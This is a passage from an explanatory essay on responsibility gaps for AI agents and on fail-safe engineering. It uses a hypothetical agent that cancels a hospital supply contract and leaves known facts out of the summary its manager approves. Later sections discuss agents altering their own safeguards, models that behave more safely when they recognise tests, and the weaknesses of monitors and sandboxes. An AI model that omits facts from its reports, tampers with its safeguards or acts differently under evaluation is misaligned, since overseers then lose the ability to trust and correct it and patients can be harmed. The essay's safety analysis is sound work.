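- **The model developer** could have tested the model more, restricted it or not released it. It knew that AI agents sometimes pursue broad goals in ways nobody wants, but it had never heard of this hospital.
- **The firm** chose to give this work to an AI agent and decided how much to spend on supervising it. It knew that some of its customers were hospitals.
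- **The manager** decided which systems the agent could use and whether a person had to approve a cancellation. She knew the customers but had little idea how the model worked.
- **The user** controlled the wording of one instruction. He knew what he meant by it, and it didn't occur to him that the agent might abandon a hospital.

None of them knew about the cancellation, but each had made a decision that helped to bring it about.

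### Matthias's argument from learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this kind of case its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. The manual of an ordinary machine describes what it will do, and so gives the operator control. The operator is responsible if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer if it does not. If a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the owner is to blame. If it explodes, the maker is.
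3. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use. The manufacturer cannot specify what it will do, and the operator cannot predict it.
4. So neither has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that learns an office building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Such a system learns by trial and error, so its makers have to let it make mistakes. Matthias accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents already, and that society shares the cost of them. He expects learning machines to make such accidents much more common, because he thinks people will not give the machines up.

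Most of today's AI agents do not fit Matthias's third step exactly, because the underlying model's weights usually stay fixed during use. The agent that cancelled the contract need not have learned anything since its release. The instruction was vague and the agent had many ways to carry it out, so nobody predicted what it would do. Matthias's argument still applies, because it requires the machine to be unpredictable but does not depend on the cause.

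The weak point in Matthias's argument is the step from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody had enough control". He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings. He calls this "a different point", but in the hospital example it may be the most important one. People also often make responsible decisions on the basis of statistics, though Matthias thinks statistics are no help because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly does not guarantee that a particular lift will. A surgeon who knows that an operation kills one patient in 100 cannot say which patient will die, but is still responsible for deciding to operate.

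### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has made no targeting error. It has reasons for the attack, such as the cost of guarding prisoners, and a human who acted on them would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could take the blame:

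- **The programmer** is responsible if the design was negligent. But the designers may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
- **The commander** accepts a risk by sending the weapon into battle, just as an officer who fires artillery accepts that some shells will miss. But if the weapon really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it is unfair to blame the commander for its choice.
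- **The machine** cannot be responsible, because holding it responsible would make sense only if people could punish it, and they can punish only something that can suffer.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be responsible themselves. He believes that in a just war somebody must be able to answer for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

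Sparrow accepts that the commander is responsible if a weapon is merely unpredictable, and he thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were of this kind. A responsibility gap arises only if a machine has a stronger kind of autonomy, whose nature he says "must remain somewhat mysterious". Without evidence that AI agents have it, the manager who let an unpredictable agent handle the firm's contracts seems responsible in much the same way as an officer who fires artillery near a village.

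Yet a shell does not choose to hit a hospital. Suppose the agent's records show that it read about the dialysis ward, calculated the saving and cancelled the contract anyway. An employee who did that would have done something seriously wrong. In Sparrow's example, too, the machine chooses the harmful act, which makes these cases different from ordinary accidents.

Requiring a person to approve each decision may not solve the problem. Sparrow expects armies to abandon this rule, because weapons that wait for approval will lose to weapons that do not. He also points out that a pilot who approves a target may be relying on information that an AI system has already interpreted. The manager would have the same difficulty if the agent sent her 400 proposed savings with a one-line summary of each.

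### Which responsibility is missing?

Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with blame, which is only one kind of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** something has gone wrong, but everyone involved has a legitimate excuse.
- **Moral accountability:** people cannot explain their actions to one another. The hospital's director telephones the manager to ask why the firm cancelled, and the manager doesn't know.
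- **Public accountability:** a public body cannot explain its decisions to citizens. This would arise if a health authority ran the agent and a private contractor refused to disclose how it worked.
- **Active responsibility:** people are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. The developer thinks about the model's abilities and the user thinks about costs, but neither thinks about patients.

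The gap in active responsibility exists before anything goes wrong and may cause the harm. It is also the easiest gap to overlook when people discuss responsibility only after an accident.

Burton and colleagues, who come from engineering, medicine, law and philosophy, describe a "semantic gap" between what the makers of an autonomous system intend and what they specify. The user in the example wanted to save money without hurting anyone, but specified only the saving. To narrow this gap, Burton and colleagues suggest that engineers, lawyers and people who know the work should discuss borderline cases before release. They would compare their judgements about these cases with their general principles and revise either until the two agreed, a method the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. A team using it might well have asked what the agent should do if the least profitable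 contract belonged to a hospital, though no team would think of every such case.

Burton and colleagues also identify a liability gap, in which the victim bears the loss because nobody has to pay compensation. English law normally makes an employer vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong, so if it replaces an employee, the firm has nothing to be vicariously liable for. An injured patient would then have to show that the firm or another company was negligent, or that a product was defective. A firm could therefore reduce its liability by replacing staff with AI agents, even if the agents were more dangerous.

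Their remedy is a law that treats the system as a person only to make its user liable. This is compatible with the artefact view, because people pay and nobody has to claim that the system really is a person. The law would be easy to apply to the cancelled contract, since a court knows roughly what a careful employee would have checked. It would be harder to apply to work that no human could do, because there is no careful employee to compare the system with.

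### A true gap or the problem of many hands?

People sometimes say that nobody is responsible for a harm when several people are each partly responsible. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies and companies had this problem long before AI.

Suppose that the developer, the firm, the manager and the user could each carry out an independent check that would catch half of all dangerous cancellations. One dangerous cancellation in 16 would get through if they all did so, compared with all 16 if nobody did. Skipping one check only doubles the number that get through, so each of the four can say that their own lapse was fairly small and that they were relying on the others. They share a lot of blame, though it may be difficult to divide. There would be a true gap in culpability only if all four had done everything that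 others could reasonably expect of them.

To sort out such cases, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, distinguish four senses in which someone can be responsible for something:

- **Causal:** they were one of its causes, though not necessarily the main one.
- **Role:** their position gives them tasks or duties connected with it.
- **Legal liability:** the law can punish them for it or make them pay compensation.
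- **Moral:** they caused it, could have chosen not to and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. They deserve blame only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that people owe one another.

Their framework gives roughly the following map of the hospital example:

| | Causal | Role | Legal liability | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Yes | Tasks, but no duties | No | No |
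| Developer | Yes | To test the model and explain its limits | Possible | If it ignored a known tendency |
| Firm | Yes | To supervise the agent and protect people from it | Possible | If it saved money on supervision |
| Manager | Yes | To limit the agent's access | Possible | If she gave it more power than it needed |
| User | Yes | To give clear instructions | Unlikely | If he ignored a warning |

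Using the map also means specifying what each person is responsible for. Porter and colleagues imagine a crewless ship that loses contact with its remote operator. Salt has covered its badly maintained cameras, its AI system fails to recognise another vessel in time, and several sailors die in the collision. The operator is not to blame for failing to steer the ship, because he couldn't, but he may be to blame for failing to warn the other crew if he could have. Similarly, the user may not be responsible for the cancellation but could still be responsible for ignoring an email on Friday evening that reported it.

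Porter and colleagues also warn about "moral crumple zones", a term for people who take the blame when a whole system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The person nearest to the machine is most at risk of being blamed, like the driver of Uber's test car. In the hospital example, this would be the user, whose name is on the instruction.

### Tracing responsibility back to an earlier decision

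A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when he hits somebody, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, and Bryson's argument about the dog owner works in a similar way. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, argue that there are no responsibility gaps, because either nobody is to blame for the harm or people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators are indirectly to blame.

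Tracing works well against the manager in the original example. She let the agent cancel any contract without approval, although she knew some customers were hospitals. She could have foreseen this kind of harm and easily prevented it.

Now suppose everybody was careful. The developer tested the model on thousands of cost-cutting tasks, and it never abandoned a vulnerable customer. The firm blocked the agent from cancelling any contract marked as a hospital's, and the manager reviewed every other cancellation. This hospital bought its tubing through a purchasing company, so its contract was not marked. The agent learned from an old email that the tubing went to the hospital, but left this out of the summary the manager approved.

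In this case, we cannot trace the harm to anyone who did wrong. If the agent had not come across the email, the harm would have been an accident that any employee might have caused, and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would be right to call it blameless. But the agent had the information, and an employee who withheld it would deserve blame. There is therefore a true gap in culpability. Such cases are probably much rarer than Matthias suggests, since he counts every harm that nobody could specifically predict.

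### Accepting responsibility in advance

People can also accept responsibility as part of a job before anything goes wrong. A government minister may resign over the mistakes of officials she has never met. Similarly, the firm could make the manager answerable for whatever the agent does, so that she would have to explain the cancellation to the hospital, apologise and find replacement tubing. This works even in the careful version of the example, because the duties she accepted don't depend on her being at fault.

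According to Porter and colleagues, however, a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. A manager who has to review 400 proposals a day cannot check them properly, and if her bonus depends on the savings, she also has a reason to approve them. Making her answerable under these conditions would only make her a crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions she could not properly check.

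Accepting the role does not make the manager guilty either. Sparrow's objection to blaming the commander applies to her too, since it is unfair to punish people for what they could not control. We can reasonably expect her to explain and repair the harm, but not to take the blame for it.

### Is the gap worth worrying about?

Some philosophers accept that there are gaps in culpability but do not find them troubling. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Society accepts this, and Simpson and Müller think it could accept similar failures of AI if developers made the risks as low as technically possible and nobody bore an unfair share of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this assumes someone can set a standard of reasonable care for AI,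 as engineers have for bridges, which is the point in dispute. They are right that this is much harder for AI agents, but their objection applies to current standards, and better ones would meet it.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges pessimists to say exactly when these gaps arise and why they matter. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that leaves people unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right that we should call something a gap only if it matters, but this is mostly a point about words and does not tell us what anyone loses in a particular case.

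Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue more specifically that if people can often avoid blame, they have less reason to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and anger may fall on a scapegoat. Strict liability and insurance can deal with much of the first two problems. In the careful version of the example, the patient would still have nobody to blame for a decision that looks like a wrong. That loss matters, but it does not threaten the whole moral and legal order in the way Matthias feared.

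Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is a practice flexible enough to include new technologies. *Responsibility gaps and technology* similarly locates the problem in how people think about responsibility, not in advanced technology. The hospital could treat the agent like an unreliable supplier and refuse to deal with it again. But it would gain little from resenting the agent, and the firm might welcome the blame falling on software.

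*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Judging by their names, the two concepts suggest different remedies. If nobody can find out who was responsible, better records may solve the problem. If the people who have to answer for an agent can't control it, the firm needs to change who does.

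### What can duties assigned in advance achieve?

Defenders of the artefact view would naturally respond to a responsibility gap by giving somebody a duty before the system goes into use. This could largely close the liability gap, because a law can make the firm pay whether or not anyone was at fault. It would also help with active responsibility, because the developer and the firm could agree by contract who has to test the agent, who has to mark the hospital contracts and who reads the warnings at weekends.

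It would help less with explanation. A public body can refuse to buy a system whose supplier will not disclose how it works, and the manager can have a duty to tell the hospital what happened, but she can pass on only what she can find out. The agent's records may contain a reason for the cancellation, but nobody can yet reliably confirm from the model's weights that this reason produced the decision.

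Assigning people duties does not make anyone blameworthy if they all fulfil those duties. Defenders of the artefact view can accept this, since people in the careful version still have to explain and repair the harm. But these defenders should not promise the patient that someone must be to blame.

The manager's duties would also not help the patient if she first heard about the cancellation on Tuesday. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that the real question about autonomous machines is whether their makers have reduced the risk to a morally acceptable level. Here, that might have required a delay before any cancellation took effect and a way to reverse it before the tubing ran out.

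## How does fail-safe design work, and what does it assume?

A delay before a cancellation takes effect would give people time to notice a bad decision before it hurt a patient, even though the judgment of the firm's AI agent would be no better. Engineers have long assumed that something will go wrong and designed systems to limit the damage. Fail-safe design in the strict sense is one of several ways to do this.

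### Hansson's four practices

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson knew of no general account of safe design. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, therefore picked out four practices that many branches of engineering share:

- **Inherently safe design** removes a hazard instead of containing it. A builder might use fireproof materials, for instance, in preference to flammable ones that somebody has to keep cool.
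- **Safety factors** give a structure more strength than it should need. Engineers who use a safety factor of 2 design a bridge to bear twice the greatest load they expect it to carry.
- **Negative feedback** makes a system shut itself down when a device fails or the operator loses control. A boiler's safety valve lets out steam when the pressure gets too high, and the dead man's handle stops a train when the driver falls asleep.
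- **Multiple independent barriers** stand one behind another, so that if the first fails the next still holds. The early barriers prevent an accident, later ones limit its consequences, and rescue services are the last resort.

Engineers prefer to remove a hazard if they can, because then they don't need a safety device to control it. If they can't remove it, they may still be able to reduce it. For example, manufacturers used to make nitroglycerine in large batches that spent two hours in the reactor. According to Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, they now make it in small continuous reactors, where it spends two minutes.

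The *Titanic* shows what can happen when designers rely too much on an early barrier. Its hull had 16 watertight compartments, and it could float with four flooded. People therefore believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Some 1,500 people died when it sank in April 1912. Hansson draws the lesson that improving the hull does not justify carrying fewer lifeboats.

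*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collected 24 principles from the literature and grouped them as inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. Safety reserves include safety factors and fixed margins, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as training, audits and warning notices.

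These practices leave open what a design should be safe against. Hansson points out that we hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses, but not usually if somebody dives off it or throws things at the boats below. Designers can often solve problems that users can't, which is a reason to give them wider responsibility, but they cannot predict every use and misuse of what they build.

### Why keep lifeboats on an unsinkable ship?

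Decision theorists say that people face risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and uncertainty when they don't. Betting on roulette is a decision under risk, and choosing between two dinner parties is a decision under uncertainty. Engineers face both, because they may have good figures for how often a well-tried component fails but not for how people will react to a new design. Drivers given better brakes, for example, have driven faster or braked later.

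Hansson argues that engineers developed some of their practices partly to deal with uncertainty. The standard accounts of safety factors give five things that the extra strength is meant to cover:

1. loads higher than expected
2. materials worse than expected
3. a faulty theory of how the structure might fail
4. ways of failing that nobody knows about
5. human error, for instance in the design.

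Engineers can partly describe the first two with statistics, although they rarely have enough data about extreme cases. The other three are mostly mistakes or gaps in the engineers' knowledge, and engineers cannot easily account for the chance that a calculation is wrong within the calculation itself.

Hansson then imagines a ship with an extremely small calculated probability of sinking. An economist works out that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and recommends leaving them out. The Hand formula would support this recommendation, because the burden of the lifeboats is greater than the expected loss. Hansson thinks a good engineer should keep the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, the result may be disastrous.

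Some decision theorists would treat the possibility of a mistake in the analysis as just another probability. Suppose a ship's calculated chance of sinking is one in a billion per voyage, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the analysis is badly wrong and the true chance is one in 10,000. The overall chance is then about one in 10 million, roughly 100 times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible error in the analysis. But I made these numbers up, and a real shipbuilder would have no reliable way to estimate them.

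Hansson's argument needs some limit, because any calculation might be wrong and no ship can carry every device that might save somebody. Lifeboats are easy to justify because they cost little compared with the ship and are useful whatever makes it sink. Sweden's plan for storing nuclear waste applies the same idea on a larger scale. Engineers would seal the waste in a copper canister, surround it with clay and bury it deep in carefully chosen rock. By the usual standards of probabilistic analysis, they would not need all three barriers, but the clay may still hold the waste if the copper fails for a reason nobody considered.

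This tradition supports the defenders of the artefact view. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe engineers as making a reactor safe by imagining what could happen inside it, but engineers also prepare for failures they have not imagined. Safe design may therefore still be able to cope with an AI system even though nobody can predict everything the system will do. But lifeboats work against unforeseen causes because the shipbuilder knows what the passengers will need if the ship sinks. A last barrier is much harder to provide against a harm whose form nobody can foresee.

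### Passive and active protection

Leveson distinguishes passive safeguards, which protect by their mere presence or fail into a safe state, from active ones, which must detect a hazard and respond to it. Air brakes on a train are passive. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so if the air line breaks, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. A bathyscaphe, a deep-diving vessel, holds its ballast with electromagnets, so if the power fails, the ballast drops and the vessel rises to the surface.

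A typical active system uses a sensor to detect that a machine is running too fast, a computer to interpret the signal and a relay to cut the power. It works only if every part works. Designers can add a device that regularly tests the sensor, and another that checks whether the tests are still running, but these can fail too. Leveson therefore prefers passive protection where possible, though it limits what designers can build and often isn't available.

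The software equivalent of the dead man's handle is a watchdog timer. A program has to keep restarting the timer, and if the program stops, the timer triggers a protective action such as a shutdown. This works well for catching a program that has crashed or frozen, but not one that runs smoothly while doing the wrong thing.

Designers also have to consider that people may disable a safeguard they find annoying. Two detectors, either of which can stop a plant, are more likely than one to catch a real emergency, but they also cause more false alarms. Leveson notes that operators are less likely to switch off a protection system if they can get back to work quickly after it has acted. Boiler operators who tied down their safety valves also wanted to avoid interruptions to their work.

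### What if stopping is dangerous?

Aircraft designers also use the term "fail-safe", but unlike a train, which can stop almost anywhere, an aircraft in flight usually has to keep working after a fault, at least until the pilots can land. Designers duplicate important parts, keep a fault in one part from spreading to others, and install warnings that show the crew what has failed. They also choose how some parts will break. For example, an engine that has lost several fan blades may shake violently enough to destroy the wing, so designers make its mounting give way first and let the engine fall off.

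A system may have other states that are safe enough between normal operation and complete shutdown. Faulty traffic lights can flash red or yellow, and a cruising spacecraft can go into a sleep state. Engineers can sometimes create a safe state by planning ahead. Early Apollo missions followed a path that would let the spacecraft coast back to Earth if its engines failed when it was due to enter lunar orbit.

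Other systems need a more drastic response. Switching off the engines of a rocket that has gone off course may not be enough, so controllers may have to blow it up. But the rocket then has to carry an explosive device, which somebody could set off by mistake. Whatever the fallback, Leveson says designers must decide in advance when the system should switch to it and how to manage the change.

### An early translation to machine learning

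In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016), Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, tried to apply Möller and Hansson's four categories to machine learning. The systems he had in mind mostly made one prediction at a time, such as whether a patient had a disease. He defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of serious harm, and argued that standard training methods deal only with risk.

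Those methods look for the model that makes the smallest average error on the training examples. If *L* measures how bad an error is, *h*(*x*) is the model's prediction for an example *x*, and *y* is the right answer, training tries to minimise

(1/*m*) × [*L*(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + *L*(*h*(*x*ₘ), *y*ₘ)]

where *m* is the number of examples. This is fine for choosing which news story to put at the top of a web page, because mistakes are cheap and the site can learn from billions of clicks. It is less satisfactory for diagnosing patients or sentencing prisoners. There, one mistake can ruin a life, and the next case may be unlike those in the training data.

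For Varshney, inherently safe design means using models that people can understand and leaving out information that does not cause the outcome. A model might learn, for example, to diagnose pneumonia partly from the type of scanner, and then fail when the hospital buys a new one. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that explaining an opaque model afterwards does not make it inherently safe, because the explanation is not the rule the model uses.

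His equivalent of a safety factor is a ratio. Let θ stand for conditions that the designer is unsure about, such as which patients the model will meet. Let *R*(*h*, θ) be the model's risk (its average loss) under those conditions, and *R**(θ) the lowest risk that any model could achieve there. The designer then chooses the model with the smallest worst-case ratio:

maximum over θ of *R*(*h*, θ) / *R**(θ)

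Suppose a hospital can choose between two models with these error rates:

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best attainable | 2% | 10% | 1 |
| Model A | 2% | 20% | 2 |
| Model B | 3% | 12% | 1.5 |

If 90% of the patients are young, Model A has the lower average error, at 3.8% against 3.9%. But if the hospital doesn't know who its patients will be, Model B is the better choice by worst-case ratio, because its error is never more than one and a half times that of the best attainable model.

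The comparison with a bridge is imperfect because a bridge's spare strength also helps against loads nobody thought of, while the ratio covers only the conditions the designer included. Even a model with a perfect ratio of 1 can be dangerous if the best attainable model makes many mistakes.

To make a model fail safely, Varshney suggests the "reject option", in which the model declines to answer and a person decides instead. The model usually declines when its confidence is low, but it can be confident in the very cases where a person is most needed. For example, a model trained to tell sick adults from healthy ones by their blood tests in effect draws a boundary between the two groups. It is least confident near the boundary, where sick and healthy adults have similar results. A newborn baby's results may be unlike anything in the training data and yet lie far from the boundary, so the model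 answers with great confidence although it has no evidence about babies. Varshney recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features, however confident the model is.

That requires a way to recognise a rare combination. Checking each measurement separately isn't enough, because a patient's age, weight and dose may all be ordinary while the three together are not. It also requires time for a person to step in. Varshney and Alemzadeh say that when a system works on a scale of milliseconds, the only suitable safeguards resemble the dead man's handle. Uber's test driver was in nearly the same position, with 0.2 seconds to step in.

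### What do safety standards say about AI?

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems doing their job. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in such systems, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

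- **Class I:** engineers can develop and review it with existing safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** nobody yet knows a set of methods that would do so.

TR 5469 expects deep learning models to fall mostly into Class II or III. An AI agent that does open-ended work probably belongs in Class III, since nobody can specify in advance everything it should do.

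The classification also depends on how engineers use the technology. At one extreme, an AI system makes decisions within a safety function. At the other, it can't affect the safety function because a barrier such as a sandbox separates them, and engineers can then apply existing methods whatever the technology's class. This is an important concession to the artefact view, because engineers can use a system they can't verify if they can verify what separates it from the safety equipment. But safety then depends on that separation, and OpenAI's sandbox shows that it can fail.

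TR 5469 holds that the principles of safe architecture are "not changed by machine learning", though they are harder to apply. It describes three arrangements, which engineers can combine:

- A monitor looks for unsafe behaviour and switches to a simpler back-up that does not use AI, or turns the power off.
- A supervisor lets the AI system act only within limits that engineers have judged safe.
- Several models work on the same problem and vote.

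Monitors, limits and voting each have a weakness. A monitor may not notice a mistake, because models often give wrong answers confidently. If the monitor itself uses AI, engineers have to show that it is independent enough of the system it watches. Limits that are too tight make the AI system behave like the limiter, so there is little point in having the AI system. Voting doesn't help if the models make the same mistake.

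TS 22440, the successor to a technical report that gives only advice, will contain requirements for use alongside existing standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. Its third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The draft scope of the new edition of IEC 61508 includes Class I software, includes Class II only in combination with TS 22440, and does not include Class III, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. The final vote on the new edition closed on 13 November, according to IEC's page of the same name (2026).

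In the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800 adds AI requirements to the existing road vehicle standards, as *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains. For AI agents, *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) suggests measuring how often an agent takes an unsafe action, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. These measurements could serve as evidence in a safety analysis, but they are not a standard.

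The gap at Class III is strong evidence that the tools need further development. It doesn't show that they fail in principle, because TR 5469 says only that nobody knew of adequate methods when it was published.

### How much do extra barriers help?

Engineers often describe a barrier by how often it fails on demand, meaning when it has to act. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Technical Requirements for Safety-Related Systems* (2011) gives four levels for protection systems. A system at the lowest level may fail as often as once in 10 demands, and one at the highest level no more than about once in 10,000.

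Several modest barriers can apparently do much better than one excellent one. If three barriers each fail once in 100 demands and are fully independent, the chance that all three fail together is

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

But suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures has a cause common to all three, such as a power cut. This common cause arises once in 1,000 demands, and when it does, all the barriers fail together. In general, if *n* barriers each fail with probability *p*, and a fraction *c* of those failures is common to all of them, the chance that they all fail is about

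*cp* + [(1 − *c*)*p*]ⁿ

The first term usually matters far more than the second, as these results for *p* = 1/100 show:

| Barriers | Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 10% | about 1 in 1,000 |

If a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that disables all the barriers, such as the loss of a shared power supply, three barriers are only 10 times as reliable as one, and a fourth adds almost nothing. Giving one of the barriers its own power supply would help more.

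Shared causes of failure are easy to miss. The *Titanic*'s compartments were separate, but one iceberg flooded too many of them for the ship to stay afloat. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had a main navigation unit and a back-up that ran the same software, and both failed from the same error within a fraction of a second.

Engineers try to avoid this by making the barriers different from one another. For instance, TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data and hardware. But the ILO Encyclopaedia warns that this may not work well for software, because most mistakes are in the specification and every team may build them in. Leveson adds that independently written versions of a program have shared many faults. The result depends almost entirely on the shared fraction, but the designer of a new system has little experience from which to estimate it.

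### Four assumptions

Some safe designs need very few assumptions. An airship without hydrogen can't have a hydrogen fire, whatever its crew does. But when engineers have to protect people from a hazard they can't remove, they generally rely on some or all of four assumptions.

Fail-safe designs assume that something can detect a failure in time. Air brakes do this without a person or a computer, by responding directly to a fall in pressure. But some sign must distinguish failure from normal working early enough for the protection to act, and there is no such sign when a model is confidently wrong about a newborn baby.

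Fail-safe designs also assume that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it. An aircraft is safe on the ground, for example, but its designer still has to make sure it can get there after a failure. TR 5469 makes a similar point about machines with momentum, where the monitor has to switch to the back-up controller while there is still room to avoid danger.

Engineers who rely on several barriers assume that the barriers fail independently. The barriers do not have to be perfectly independent, but engineers have to make sure that failures with a shared cause are rare, and have some idea how rare they are.

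The last assumption is that the system does not interfere with its own safeguards. Hansson's examples do not require him to state this, since a boiler cannot tie down its own safety valve, although an operator can. The draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, but it leaves the detailed precautions to separate security standards. An AI agent with control of a computer might be able to change the software meant to restrain it, even without malice, just to finish a task. The barrier arithmetic would then no longer apply. A failure rate of one in 100 demands holds when the demands arise more or less by chance, and a system that searched for the cases in which the barrier fails could make it fail far more often.

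## Do the assumptions of fail-safe design hold for AI agents?

Fail-safe design normally assumes that something can detect a failure in time, that a safe state exists, and that barriers fail independently. AI agents make all three assumptions less likely to hold, even when they don't resist their safeguards. For example, when the firm's AI agent cancelled the hospital's tubing contract, it had read the accounts correctly, found a real saving and given proper notice. A device that monitors for crashes, overheating or power loss would have detected nothing wrong, because the agent had not malfunctioned.

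### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In December 1999, NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander as it descended to the surface of Mars. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief signal from sensors in the legs, which jolted as they unfolded. The software would then have registered the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. In that case, the legs, sensors and software all worked as specified.

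Nancy Leveson uses this accident to argue that safety is a property of a whole system, not of its parts. In her account, an accident happens when the controls on a system do not keep it within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason. Every controller, human or machine, acts on a model of what it controls. If the model is wrong, the controller may give a command that would be right in a different situation. The lander's software gave a command that would have been right if the spacecraft had already been on the ground. The firm's agent had a model that included the contract's cost but not the patients who depended on the contract.

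Leveson's method for finding such hazards in advance is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It has four steps:

1. State the losses to prevent, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands going down and the feedback coming back up.
3. For each command, ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
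4. Ask what could make a controller do this, including a wrong model of the situation.

At the tubing firm, the loss would be harm to a patient, and the dangerous condition would be a hospital without supplies. Cancelling a contract is unsafe if the customer has no other supplier, and the agent might cancel because it doesn't know this. The analysis leads to a rule that no human or machine may cancel a contract before checking that the customer can buy elsewhere. Analysts can reach this rule without predicting which contract the agent would cancel, so STPA answers part of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's objection about unpredictable systems.

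Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published plan for keeping an AI system under control and found that the method can identify causes of harm that less structured methods may miss. He also noted that the leading AI companies did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

STPA has a weakness here, though, because it works through a list of commands. A train driver has only a few, but an AI agent at a computer can give any command that the computer accepts. Analysts can group these by effect, such as paying, deleting or sending, but they still have to think of every group that matters. They also have to turn the result into something a monitor can measure, and it is harder to build a sensor for "this customer has nowhere else to buy" than for steam pressure.

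### Tests that a model recognises

If failures are hard to detect in use, developers have more reason to look for them in tests before release. But a test is poor evidence if the system detects it and behaves differently. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and turn on their full emissions controls only during them. An AI model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone programming it to.

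In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. A score of 0.83 means that, given one example of each kind, the model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time.

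A model may behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test, but if it behaves more safely when it does, testing can greatly understate the danger. Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1% of real tasks, never does so when it recognises a test, and recognises 80% of tests. Its developer will see the dangerous behaviour in only 0.2% of tests and will think the model is five times safer than it is. Running more tests of the same kind will not correct this error.

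### Where can an AI agent safely stop?

Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can cause harm, unlike stopping a train between two stations, which delays the train but leaves it intact. Suppose a company tells an agent to move 100,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each old copy as it goes, and somebody stops it after 60,000. The sales staff, who use the new database, can't find the other 40,000 customers. The billing program still reads the old database, so it doesn't bill the 60,000 customers whose records were moved. Restarting the agent might be dangerous, but leaving the records split between the two databases is harmful too.

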